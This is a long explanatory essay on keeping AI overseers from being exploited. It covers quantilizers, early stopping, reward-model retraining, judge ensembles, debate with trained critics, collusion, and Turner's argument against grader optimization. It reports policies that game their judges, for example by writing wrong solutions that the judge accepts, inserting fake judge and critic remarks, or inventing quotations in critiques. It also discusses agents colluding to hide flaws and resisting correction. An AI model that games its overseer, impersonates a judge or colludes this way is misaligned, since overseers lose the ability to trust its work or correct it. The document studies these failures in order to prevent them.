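Turner objects that someone still has to choose the base distribution and q. He questions whether, if the base gives every possible plan the same probability, any top fraction would consist mostly of plans that do what people wanted. A quantilizer could also draw from what people do, but the guarantee then depends on how rarely their actions cause harm. Confirming that harm is very rare in the base would take the same enormous tests as confirming that an overseer's errors are rare.

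A human base also limits how useful the agent can be. Suppose only one in a million managers' plans would be good enough for the task. Then q must be about one in a million, and with a base harm of 0.0001, the limit on expected harm is 100. If harm is measured as the probability of disaster, this limit guarantees nothing, because a probability can't exceed 1.

Ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose managers send a letter with a short deadline once in 100 decisions, and after sending one, they close the files of people who don't reply once in 100 times. They would do both once in 10,000 times. If U ranks both steps highest, a quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.01 always does both. If it chooses the whole sequence at once, it does both at most once in 100 times, but it can't easily adapt to events.

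A simple way to approximate a quantilizer is to sample 1,000 plans and choose randomly among the ten best. Building the same restraint into an agent that carries out long tasks is harder. According to a reply in a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### The argument for a principled limit

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers should limit the optimization of general-purpose AI because they can't know in advance when it will become harmful. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, since models have limited capacity, data are finite and training stops short of the best solution. The objective also fails to capture everything its designers want. According to recent mathematical results, the outcome of strong optimization depends mainly on whether very large gaps between the objective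 and the real goal are more common than very large values of the real goal. Developers can't check this because they have no exact statement of the real goal.

Maier and colleagues think it plausible that continued optimization leads to harm by default. They also expect capable agents to resist correction, because staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. Crossing the limit could therefore be irreversible. They propose stopping optimization early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting a model's capacity so that it can't optimize further.

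The argument supports caution but doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and developers can't judge whether a margin is enough without knowing where the danger begins. The mathematical results also apply to particular families of distributions, and the claim that real objectives belong to the harmful kind is a judgment about what is likely. Developers can sometimes predict trouble from flaws they already know about, as Lyu and colleagues did. Restricting the capacity of an overseer's agents seems the less promising proposal, since an 8-billion-parameter policy fooled much larger judges.

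Every limit on the search also leads to worse plans on average when the overseer is right. If the overseer in the worked example had no blind spot, the best of 10,000 plans would have an expected V of 2.72, compared with 1.89 for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The hospital would see higher scores from the stronger search whether or not the blind spot existed, so its records would show the loss from limiting the search more clearly than the benefit.

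### Retraining on discovered errors

Developers can also collect outputs that fooled the overseer, have people label them correctly and train the overseer again. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate what this would achieve. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is:

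R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining adds βd log k to the final score. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and natural logarithms, the gold score under one reward model rises to a peak of 2.7, then falls back to its starting value at d = 7.4. With four reward models used in succession, the gold score at the same distance is 10.2.

The formula can't hold for ever-larger k, because it would predict unlimited improvement. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the stages became too short, and they did not test their assumptions. Retraining also leaves α unchanged in this model, so it doesn't remove losses from ordinary noise in the scores.

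Repairs work better if correcting one exploit also prevents similar ones. The blocked flaws in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues and the repaired versions of KataGo give little reason to expect this. Adding rules to a judge's instructions did no better. Liu and colleagues tried this after early policies produced manipulative answers, but a later policy still fooled the gold standard. Retraining the judge on those answers might have worked better.

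### Several judges and penalties for uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of overseers that score the same plan. A cautious hospital could use the lowest of their scores, so a bad plan would have to fool all of them. Suppose each of four overseers wrongly approves one plan in 100. If their errors are independent, all four wrongly approve only one plan in 100 million. But if a tenth of each overseer's errors come from a misunderstanding that all four overseers share, they all wrongly approve about one plan in 1,000. Training would then tend to find plans that exploit the shared errors, because only those plans are rewarded.

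Overseers trained on similar data or built from similar models will probably share many errors. Gao and colleagues mention that different reward models' outputs are substantially correlated. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the policy that learned to mislead its small judge also misled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so an ensemble of all three would have done little to stop it. An ensemble that included gpt-oss-120b could have helped against their other policies, which fooled only the judges they trained against. But none of these policies trained against several judges at once, so the experiments don't show how long an ensemble would resist a policy trained against it.

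Disagreement between overseers can also serve as a measure of uncertainty. Developers can then subtract a penalty from each plan's score:

adjusted score = average score − c × standard deviation

In the earlier example with five good familiar plans and five bad unfamiliar ones, an unfamiliar plan won about 80% of the time. If the hospital knows the standard deviation of the errors for each kind of plan and subtracts it from each plan's score, an unfamiliar plan wins about 29% of the time. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers this to about 3%.

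The penalty works only if the uncertainty estimates are right. If all the overseers give the deadline plan a score of 9, their standard deviation is zero and so is the penalty. The penalty also discourages good ideas that are unfamiliar. If an unfamiliar plan is really worth 25, but its scores have a standard deviation of 20 and the hospital subtracts twice that, its adjusted score averages −15, so the hospital would usually choose an ordinary plan instead.

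### When people keep correcting the overseer

In an online exchange, Gleave discussed whether continued human correction could solve the problem of agents exploiting their overseers. The other participant saw the problem mainly as one of sample efficiency, meaning how much human feedback it takes to produce good behaviour.

Gleave mostly agreed for the simplest case, in which people judge outputs from a recent version of the policy. Developers retrain the reward model on those judgments, train the policy against it and repeat the process. If the policy exploits the reward model, people see the bad outputs and mark them down. At worst, the policy keeps moving from one exploit to the next. Gleave considered that outcome useless but probably not very dangerous, and expected the process to work in practice with enough human data and careful tuning.

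They disagreed about how much feedback would be enough. As Gleave understood it, the other participant saw little reason to expect trouble because training on human feedback already worked, was fairly efficient and improved as models grew. Gleave replied that the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, behaved better than models that only imitate internet text, but this was a low standard. People also hear mostly about the successes. Some tasks may need far more feedback than others, and companies under commercial pressure may train systems for them anyway, using less reliable measures of success.

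Gleave also thought that making overseers hard to exploit could change how the need for feedback grows, perhaps from exponential to linear. Suppose a hospital plan has 20 features that can each be present or absent. If the overseer can learn the effect of each feature separately, it may need feedback on a few dozen plans. If every combination can allow a different exploit, there are more than a million combinations to check. Even a large improvement in efficiency wouldn't help much then if the number of features kept growing.

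Another question was whether repeatedly rewarding a policy for exploits would change how it behaves elsewhere. The other participant doubted it would matter much. Gleave was unsure, but thought an overseer's robustness would remain a concern even if developers restarted the policy from scratch after every update.

### Exploits that people miss or cannot undo

The argument for continued correction depends on people recognising exploits when they see them. Suppose hospital managers compare the deadline plan with an honest plan and see the problem only 30% of the time. They prefer the deadline plan in the other 70% of comparisons. Under the standard model of human comparisons, U fits these choices best when it scores the deadline plan higher by:

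ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Collecting a million more comparisons from the same managers would only make the estimate of this wrong difference more precise. The policy could also settle on the deadline plan, so the process might converge without fixing anything.

Gleave accepted that correction stops working when outputs are too complex for people to judge. The best reply he could see was to train the overseer to imitate people on cases they can judge and to answer "I don't know" on the rest, including exploits. Scalable oversight methods, which already have to deal with many cases that people can't judge, could then try to reduce the number of "I don't know" answers. He thought that recognising exploits as unknown would still be hard, but probably easier than judging them all correctly, which he suspected was impossible.

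An exploit also does more harm if hospitals act on each approval before correcting the overseer. If agents only draft plans during training and nobody carries them out, an exploit wastes computing and labellers' time. But suppose 1,000 hospitals each submit 50 proposals a year for real use, and 10% of the proposals exploit a new blind spot. Even if people recognised every exploit and corrected the overseer once a week, the overseer would wrongly approve about 96 proposals before each correction.

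Seeing the results of a plan can help people recognise an exploit they missed when they reviewed it. After a few months, doctors might notice that patients removed from the waiting list were arriving at emergency departments with advanced disease. Correcting the overseer would then protect later patients but not the ones already harmed. If a single false approval could cause an irreversible disaster, people would have to catch the mistake before the plan went ahead.

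## Giving the overseer a critic

An overseer that developers have retrained, or protected with a KL penalty, still judges each proposal without help. Debate adds a second agent, which is rewarded for persuading the overseer that the first agent's proposal is wrong. An agent that is good at finding the overseer's blind spots should also be good at noticing when another agent has found one, and this reward gives it a reason to point that out.

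*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training AI systems this way on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. In its version, two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The agents choose their own answers, which may be the same, so the rules never force either agent to lie. Many later experiments use an AI judge and have one agent, the proposer, offer a solution and the other, the critic, respond to it.

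### What each agent earns

Suppose the hospital's agent submits the plan to remove patients who miss a five-day deadline, and claims it won't harm anyone's care. A critic answers that the plan adds no appointments, so the people it removes will go untreated. The overseer might not have thought of this, but it can easily check whether the plan adds appointments.

The overseer then votes several times. If a share r of its votes go to the proposer, the proposer's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. These invented figures show the proposer's reward for the deadline plan and for an honest plan to open evening clinics:

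| Plan | Overseer alone | With a useful critic | With a critic the overseer always believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day deadline | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Evening clinics | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 |

With the overseer alone, training favours the deadline plan. Adding the useful critic makes training favour the clinics, and the critic earns 0.875 for exposing the deadline plan and 0.5 for criticising the clinics. The critic can be somewhat unfair to honest plans, as long as its criticism lowers the reward for bad plans more. If the overseer believes every criticism, the critic always earns 1, but both plans earn 0, so the proposer can't learn which is better.

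### Why the honest side might win

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, Alice states how many primes there are below about a billion, which is too many for the judge to count. She also has to state how many fall in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too, and Bob, who has to know where the lie is, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check with a simple test.

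Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who checks solutions alone can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. With perfect play, debate lets the same judge handle problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) makes the case for training on the grounds that, where a suitable set of rules exists, the agent arguing for the correct answer can expect more reward than its opponent. These results assume that the judge performs its own small part correctly.

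Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest agent took turns revealing pixels, each arguing for a digit it had announced in advance, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images. The lies that still worked clustered on a few digits, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. This was probably because agents could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest agent couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would be bright.

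*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) predicts that debate will give more accurate judgments as agents become more capable, as long as their skill at refuting arguments grows along with their skill at making them.

### Training with a critic

In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a policy trained against a judge alone learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The researchers repeated the training with a critic. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The policy initially solved slightly fewer, but soon surpassed the judge.

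The same policy learned both roles. It wrote a solution and then, under different instructions, a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. It could reason in private before writing each one. The judge read both before voting. The reward for each role did not depend on the answer key.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
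| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key, but that is only two percentage points. The critic's effect after accuracy peaked matters more. With the judge alone, accuracy then fell as the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak, so developers would have less need to find the right moment to stop training.

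The comparison combines three runs with the judge alone and four with a critic, and only one run used the answer key. The researchers estimated a 99.9% chance that the critic raised peak accuracy, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only half of each batch to writing solutions, so slower training may account for part of the delay in exploitation. However, when the researchers matched earlier and later versions of the two agents, neither clearly improved after about 40% of training, so the policy did not seem to be gradually moving towards an exploit.

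When trained with the judge alone, the policy began to add comments to its solutions in which it posed as the judge or the critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

One problem describes a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive during the day in numbered order, each going on top, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The policy answered 128, assuming that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon, and counting these cases gives 704. The policy's solution also included imagined remarks from a critic who found no flaws and a judge who found it easy to follow, and the real judge accepted the solution.

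These impersonations did not develop when there was a critic, although the policy still took shortcuts. In one debate, it calculated the smallest possible value of an expression using a condition that was necessary but not sufficient. The critic pointed out in a few sentences that no three positive numbers could produce that value, and the judge rejected the solution.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

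Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The judge's reliability held up worst when it worked alone, better with a critic, and best when the proposer could also reply. With the reply, the policy became almost as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a critic. The reply made no difference with the standard judge, whose performance was already holding up.

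The debates did not become more honest. Critics facing the weak judge often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Proposers replied with accusations and text in capital letters. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw both sides, which suggests that opposing exaggerations can partly cancel out.

### When the critic exploits the judge

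The main results depended on the word limits. In preliminary runs without them, critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate because the judge tended to believe long criticism, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that agents trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

A strict limit on length keeps out empty criticism, but it can also keep out the criticism the overseer most needs. A critic can point out an arithmetic slip in 50 words, but it may need several pages to explain how a hospital plan would harm patients through a chain of small changes.

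Telling the critic to be honest didn't solve the problem. In some runs, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because attacking earned it more reward. Training can also override a harmful instruction. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers that would deceive the judge, it learned to ignore the instruction, and its peak accuracy was about as high as usual.

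A critic that recognises an error may still fail to persuade the judge. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic according to the answer key, and it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. It improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change.

In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case whatever the facts. They don't mind if the critic lies, because they use only the proposer's solution after training. But they found many of its attempts at persuasion silly, and worry that limiting these attempts may keep out substantial objections. The critic also has an advantage that instructions can't remove, because it sees the finished solution and can adapt to it, while the proposer has to prepare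 for any possible criticism.

### Why similar experiments gave different results

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which another team also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. Solutions became more accurate, but exploitation of the judge got worse. Critics learned to harshly criticize correct solutions, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In a longer version, critics first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

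The other team used easier problems, many of which its policy could already solve. If most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find and can get more reward by inventing them. In the longer version the critic also spoke last, whereas Kenton and colleagues let the proposer speak last whenever there was a third turn. Their critics also had much tighter word limits. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

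Critics that haven't trained against the judge have had less chance to learn its weaknesses. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested such critics with five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its own answer and there was no critic. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs, with correct and incorrect answers weighted equally. In those pairs, the share of incorrect answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

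The critic helped when it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often repeated its claims without checking them. A critic can make an overseer less careful. Among the correct verdicts reviewed with the gpt-oss models, judges did their own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one.

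Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement had no measurable benefit. The researchers also tested whether more computing would help as much as a critic by using a second proposer instead on the programming tasks, and found that it did not help as much.

The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. After adding a mathematics task, *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) instead described the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge. The original paper had found that the judge's general capability didn't predict which pairs would benefit.

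Without training any models, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, generated 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution. It then measured the effect of having the proposer, the critic or both submit the best of several attempts. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy, while adding a critic raised it. Selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference. Letting the proposer reply helped on two kinds of task but lowered accuracy on formal mathematical proofs.

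Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, so they consider it essential to train the two agents together. A policy in training can learn tricks that work against a fixed critic on many problems, but choosing the best of ten solutions to one problem doesn't let it learn them. Arcadia Alignment's debaters also couldn't reason privately, so critics sometimes raised several false objections before a real one, which may have made the judge suspicious.

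### When the overseer's values are wrong

In the hospital example, the critic told the overseer a fact it had missed. Suppose instead that the overseer already knows the removed patients will go untreated but gives this too little weight. The critic's objection is then true but barely changes the score, so training teaches the critic to replace it with one that changes the score more, such as a complaint about the plan's budget. Because its reward comes from U, the critic learns to raise what matters by U, even if something else matters more by V.

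A critic can still help if the overseer holds other values that count against the plan. The critic might point out that the overseer rejected a similar plan last year because patients went untreated, and ask what makes this case different. This works only if the overseer can recognise the inconsistency and give it enough weight.

Irving and colleagues raised the same worry about people in 2018. They thought someone could reasonably trust debate to identify a cat in a picture but doubt that it works for complex moral questions, because people may not give up moral views that were wrong from the start. People also tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion.

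Recent experiments suggest that debate can overcome some mistaken beliefs about facts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about the subject. They chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which might argue for either statement, didn't help. Even after the debate, people did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

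AI judges started with much higher accuracy but did not improve consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although chance could explain that fall. If people and AI judges respond differently to a debate, experiments with one may not reliably predict results for the other.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how well people judge disputed claims about COVID-19 with help from AI. People judged the claims more accurately when they watched a debate than when they consulted a single AI adviser, and their confidence better matched their accuracy. This was true even of people who began with strong beliefs. The claims were politically contested, but they had factual answers that the researchers could use to score people's judgments.

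*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, including moral ones, and found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already held. This could help if their beliefs are sound, but it could also make an AI critic less effective against a moral mistake it shares. The study couldn't measure whether judges became more accurate, because the questions had no agreed answers.

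Kenton and colleagues expect an AI judge to have more trouble telling sound reasoning from flattery or plausible talk on subjective questions than in mathematics. They suggest testing debate on such questions with smaller agents, using a more powerful AI judge's verdicts as the answer key. This would show whether the smaller judge agrees with the larger one, but it would not reveal a moral error that both make.

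### Errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. It proposes debate rules that let the critic manipulate some of the judge's answers. If the proposer's claim survives this, it is less likely to depend on a few wrong judgments.

Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment when many questions have no known correct answer. His objection is especially serious for an overseer's values. Developers can estimate how often a judge makes arithmetic mistakes, but to estimate how often it makes moral mistakes, they need a better source of moral judgments than the judge. Even a small ε would not be enough if agents could steer debates towards questions the judge gets wrong.

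### Blind spots the debaters share

Critics often come from the same family of models as the judge. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini models in every role, and Elasky and colleagues took each pair they tested from a single family. *When does debate help a weak judge* acknowledges that a critic from the judge's own family might miss the same errors, and describes plans to test critics from other families.

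If the proposer, critic and overseer all treat silence as a decision to leave the waiting list, none of them flags the error. As with an ensemble of overseers, training then tends to favour bad plans that exploit the shared error.

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges might be more reliable than one judge. This has some support among people. Carro and colleagues found that the accuracy of panels of human judges, with votes weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate. But none of their methods for combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy.

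Shared errors help to explain why. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors on panels of a single AI model, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always coincide. On one test, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for panels of Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.95, averaging seven judges reduces error about as much as having 1.04 independent judges. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

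In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than its best member. Models that discussed their verdicts did no better than the strongest participant working alone.

Discussion can spread errors. Carro and colleagues found that on panels of similar AI judges, a minority with the correct answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. The pattern reversed on diverse panels. A critic trained on different data, or a specialist in patient safety, might therefore notice something that a copy of the proposer would miss, but using a model from a different company doesn't guarantee this.

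### Whether the agents could collude

In a single debate, the proposer's and critic's rewards always add up to 1, so the two agents can't both earn more by cooperating. They could still cooperate if they wanted something besides reward. For instance, if both favoured one supplier, the critic might raise only a harmless objection to a plan to buy from that supplier and let the plan pass.

Training discourages the critic from hiding flaws as long as it sometimes exposes them. Kenton and colleagues generated several critiques of the same solution, and those that exposed a real flaw would normally earn more reward than those that hid it, so training would make exposing flaws more common. But if every critique hides the flaw, they all earn about the same reward, and training has no honest critique to reinforce.

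Kenton and colleagues therefore see debate mainly as a way to train agents that aren't yet misaligned enough to collude. Developers can't rely on a debate to reveal the truth if they suspect the two agents of working together. The researchers suggest training agents for debate first, then sometimes running the full debate after deployment to catch bad behaviour. The order matters because agents that have learned to compete for the judge's approval are more likely to expose each other than agents that start with a common plan.

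## Agents that share the values instead of seeking approval

Retraining the overseer, limiting the search and adding a critic all leave the agents working for the overseer's approval. Alex Turner argues that giving them this aim is the mistake. An agent that wanted the hospital's patients to get treatment would have no reason to look for plans the overseer wrongly approves. Turner made this case in 2022 essays that rely mainly on thought experiments, and other AI safety researchers answered him at length.

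### What counts as grader optimization

An agent engages in grader optimization if a grader's output is the main or only thing it tries to maximize. It looks for the plan p with the highest possible Grader(p). An agent can use a grader without doing this. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun has graded five plans, but his goal is to have a good day. He would be a grader optimizer if his only goal were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun.

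An agent could exploit a grader's mistakes even if the grader is hypothetical. For example, an agent could aim for plans that Albert Einstein would have rated highly after thinking about them for a while. Nobody can tamper with Einstein's verdict, but the agent could still look for a bad plan that he would have rated highly.

Turner thinks the difference between caring about diamonds and caring about evaluations of diamonds is larger than it looks. He expects that two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, would both still make diamonds if they became superintelligent. An AI that cares only about how highly someone rates its diamond-making might make none.

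### The two children

In Turner's main example, a mother wants her son to stop goofing off at school, and we suppose she can choose what he cares about. Turner calls the son "value-child" if he cares about working hard and behaving well, and "evaluation-child" if he cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. Evaluation-child chooses a plan by imagining how she would rate it.

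At first both children work hard, evaluation-child because he can't think of a better way to earn a high rating. Then he comes to understand his mother better. She has a crush on his gym teacher, and without realising it she gives slightly higher ratings to plans that bring her son near the teacher. He starts working a little less hard and spending a little more time near the gym.

If evaluation-child became far more intelligent, he could study his mother's judgment as if it were a computer program. He might find that a strange series of marks on a blackboard, or an extremely persuasive speech, would make her answer "10 million" where honest work earns an 8 or a 9. Value-child could become just as intelligent and still not want to give the speech, because he cares about working hard and giving the speech isn't working hard.

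The two children behave more differently as they become more capable, because both have more plans to choose from and only evaluation-child chooses by rating. An approval-seeking hospital agent that can only rearrange rotas has to earn approval with good rotas. Once it can also predict how the overseer will react to a reply deadline, it can use a deadline to get approval more easily.

### What the argument leaves alone

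Turner's claim is about what motivates a trained agent, and he doesn't object to using a grader during training. If someone watches a robot bump around a room and rewards it whenever it touches a diamond, the rewards reshape how the robot makes decisions, and it may end up caring about diamonds without ever thinking about rewards. A commenter who defended Turner's view gave the example of a simulated agent that learned from human feedback to do a backflip. Nobody had to define a backflip precisely, and the commenter thought the agent learned to do backflips rather than to track what its evaluators would say.

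Grader optimization is also less dangerous when an agent has few options. Turner expects little trouble from an approval-seeking agent with a handful of possible actions, but serious trouble if an action can be three paragraphs of English. A grader that approves only one exact plan is safe too, but people would have to know that plan already. He is concerned with agents that people rely on for good plans they couldn't have specified themselves.

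For such agents, he was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an agent as intelligent as the grader, and about 90% confident that nobody would do so even if the grader were reasonably smarter than the agent. These are personal estimates. The small policy that fooled gpt-oss-120b is consistent with them, but it doesn't show that every future overseer will be exploitable.

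Changing what agents want is therefore only part of the remedy. If developers keep using a flawed overseer's score as the reward, training can reinforce exploits that no agent intends.

### The non-adversarial principle

Turner also appeals to Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle, which holds that people shouldn't build a program that searches for ways to harm them, just as they wouldn't build a toaster with a tiny refrigerator that cools the toast while the heating element warms it. If such a program is running, its designers have already made a mistake, and they are wasting computing power even if it never finds a way to do harm.

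A system in which agents seek an overseer's approval breaks this rule. The agents look for anything the overseer will approve, including things it would approve by mistake, and the overseer spends its effort trying not to be fooled. More capable agents are also better at finding the overseer's errors. Turner advises against adding more graders or smarter ones to fix this, because the agents would still be working against them.

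The principle is a reason to prefer another design if one is available, but it doesn't show that every adversarial arrangement fails. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a critic rewarded for attacking solutions kept the judge reliable for longer. Wei Dai pointed out that charitable funders receive proposals from people who may be trying to exploit them. The funders respond by making their evaluations harder to fool, and they continue to make grants.

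Turner replied that funders have to do this because the world already contains people who want status and power. Someone designing a system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with applicants who care only about the funders' opinion. Developers of an AI overseer have only some of that designer's freedom, because they choose how to train the agents but can't simply choose what the agents will want.

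### Why imperfect values might be enough

Turner uses "value" to mean an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A person who values candy might have thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy when it is in view, planning to get some when hungry, and salivating at the word. Someone who stopped salivating at the word would still value candy. The person also isn't trying to maximize an internal candy score, so their own planning doesn't target imperfect habits.

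An agent's values can also guide what it thinks about. Suppose value-child's friends are talking about a video game before class. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream through mathematics and learn less, so he finds an excuse to leave. Similarly, an agent that wants diamonds and knows that clever arguments can mislead it should predict that looking for such arguments will lead to fewer diamonds. It therefore has a reason to avoid fooling itself, whereas evaluation-child succeeds by fooling the judge in his head.

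Turner accepts that such an agent can still make terrible mistakes. In an objection he discusses, value-child reads some popular neuroscience, decides that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and asks a friend to operate. One value can also distort how an agent applies another. An agent with a taste for luxury might justify buying a golden laptop by emphasising how the purchase would help the economy. Turner claims that an agent with values of its own doesn't look for such errors on purpose, so it should make fewer of them.

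He adds that he usually considers at most three plans when making a decision. In the hospital example, where one plan in 10,000 is a deadline plan, three random plans have a 0.03% chance of including one, compared with 63% for 10,000 plans. Considering fewer plans also reduces the benefit: the winner of three plans has an expected V of about 0.6, compared with about 1.7 for the winner of 200. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the essays with Turner, replied that considering few plans provides no safety by itself, because the agent's training determines which plans come to mind. If half of the agent's ideas are deadline plans, three ideas have an 87.5% chance of including at least one.

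### Whether capable agents can avoid the search

One commenter objected that planning is too useful to give up. AI systems may become powerful partly by generating many plans and choosing whichever scores highest on some measure of value. There are reasons to think such systems would tend to take power away from people, but the commenter knew of no safe substitute. Developers could refuse to build them only if planning proved ineffective or everyone could be persuaded to stop. Even then, agents might learn to plan this way internally.

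Turner answered that agents can plan without grader optimization. He conceded that he had no proposal for gaining the benefits of search without its risks, and said that a capable value-child with bad values would kill people. He claimed only that motivating an agent by evaluations adds a very hard problem that developers could avoid.

Dai also argued that an AI that searches for the best plan as thoroughly as possible might outcompete another developer's AI that doesn't. Turner thought such a thorough search would be a disadvantage, because it has to consider the plans most likely to mislead the agent, which then has to spend effort guarding against each of them. In Turner's view, a sensible agent would leave those parts of the search unexplored.

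Dai wasn't satisfied, because an agent still chooses among the plans it does consider. People have values of their own and avoid obvious traps, yet they fall for scams and join cults. Dai thought many strange ideologies came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a human society might have to search as much as that society does, and could come across as many dangerous ideas. Turner said the point about religions had raised his estimate of how common such ideas are. He still thought agents seeking errors in a grader would face a much worse problem.

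Dai's objection makes it less reassuring that an agent considers only three plans. If agents at 1,000 hospitals each prepare 50 proposals a year and consider three plans for each, they consider 150,000 plans a year, including about 15 deadline plans. An agent that cares about patients has a chance to notice what is wrong with each of the 15, but it may miss some.

### Whether the conflict has only moved out of sight

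Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued that giving agents values of their own hides the conflict without removing it. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to value diamonds. The AI forms its own concept of a diamond, which differs slightly from the programmer's, and later finds a cheap material that fits only its own concept. The programmer would call this an exploit, while the AI would see a clever way to make many diamonds. The same thing happens with a grader when its concept differs from the programmer's. According to Byrnes, the conflict seems to disappear because the description of value-child leaves the programmer out.

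Byrnes also suspected that Turner's real objection was to simple, unchanging graders that face an enormous range of possible plans. After they talked further, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and clarified his definition of grader optimization. The clarification didn't show that an AI's concepts would be close enough to a programmer's.

Turner argues separately that the agent's values needn't be perfect. He is confident that if he gradually became far more intelligent, he would still bring about a future his brother was happy with, even though he understands his brother's wishes imperfectly. He infers that an imperfect grasp of someone else's values doesn't have to become disastrous as an agent grows more capable. His evidence is his own introspection about one family relationship. He also considers the objection that evolution gave people a special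 ability to care about relatives, which an AI would lack. He replies that evolution explains how the ability arose but not why it works so well.

Shah limited Turner's argument by distinguishing the loss of one small habit from learning to value the wrong thing altogether. Losing a habit usually leaves the value recognisable, as in the candy example. But if people mistakenly reward an AI for producing pictures of diamonds, it may come to want pictures. If they reward it for thinking about making pretty, transparent rocks, it may eventually fill the universe with quartz. Such an agent would cause harm just by sincerely pursuing its values, without looking for errors in them.

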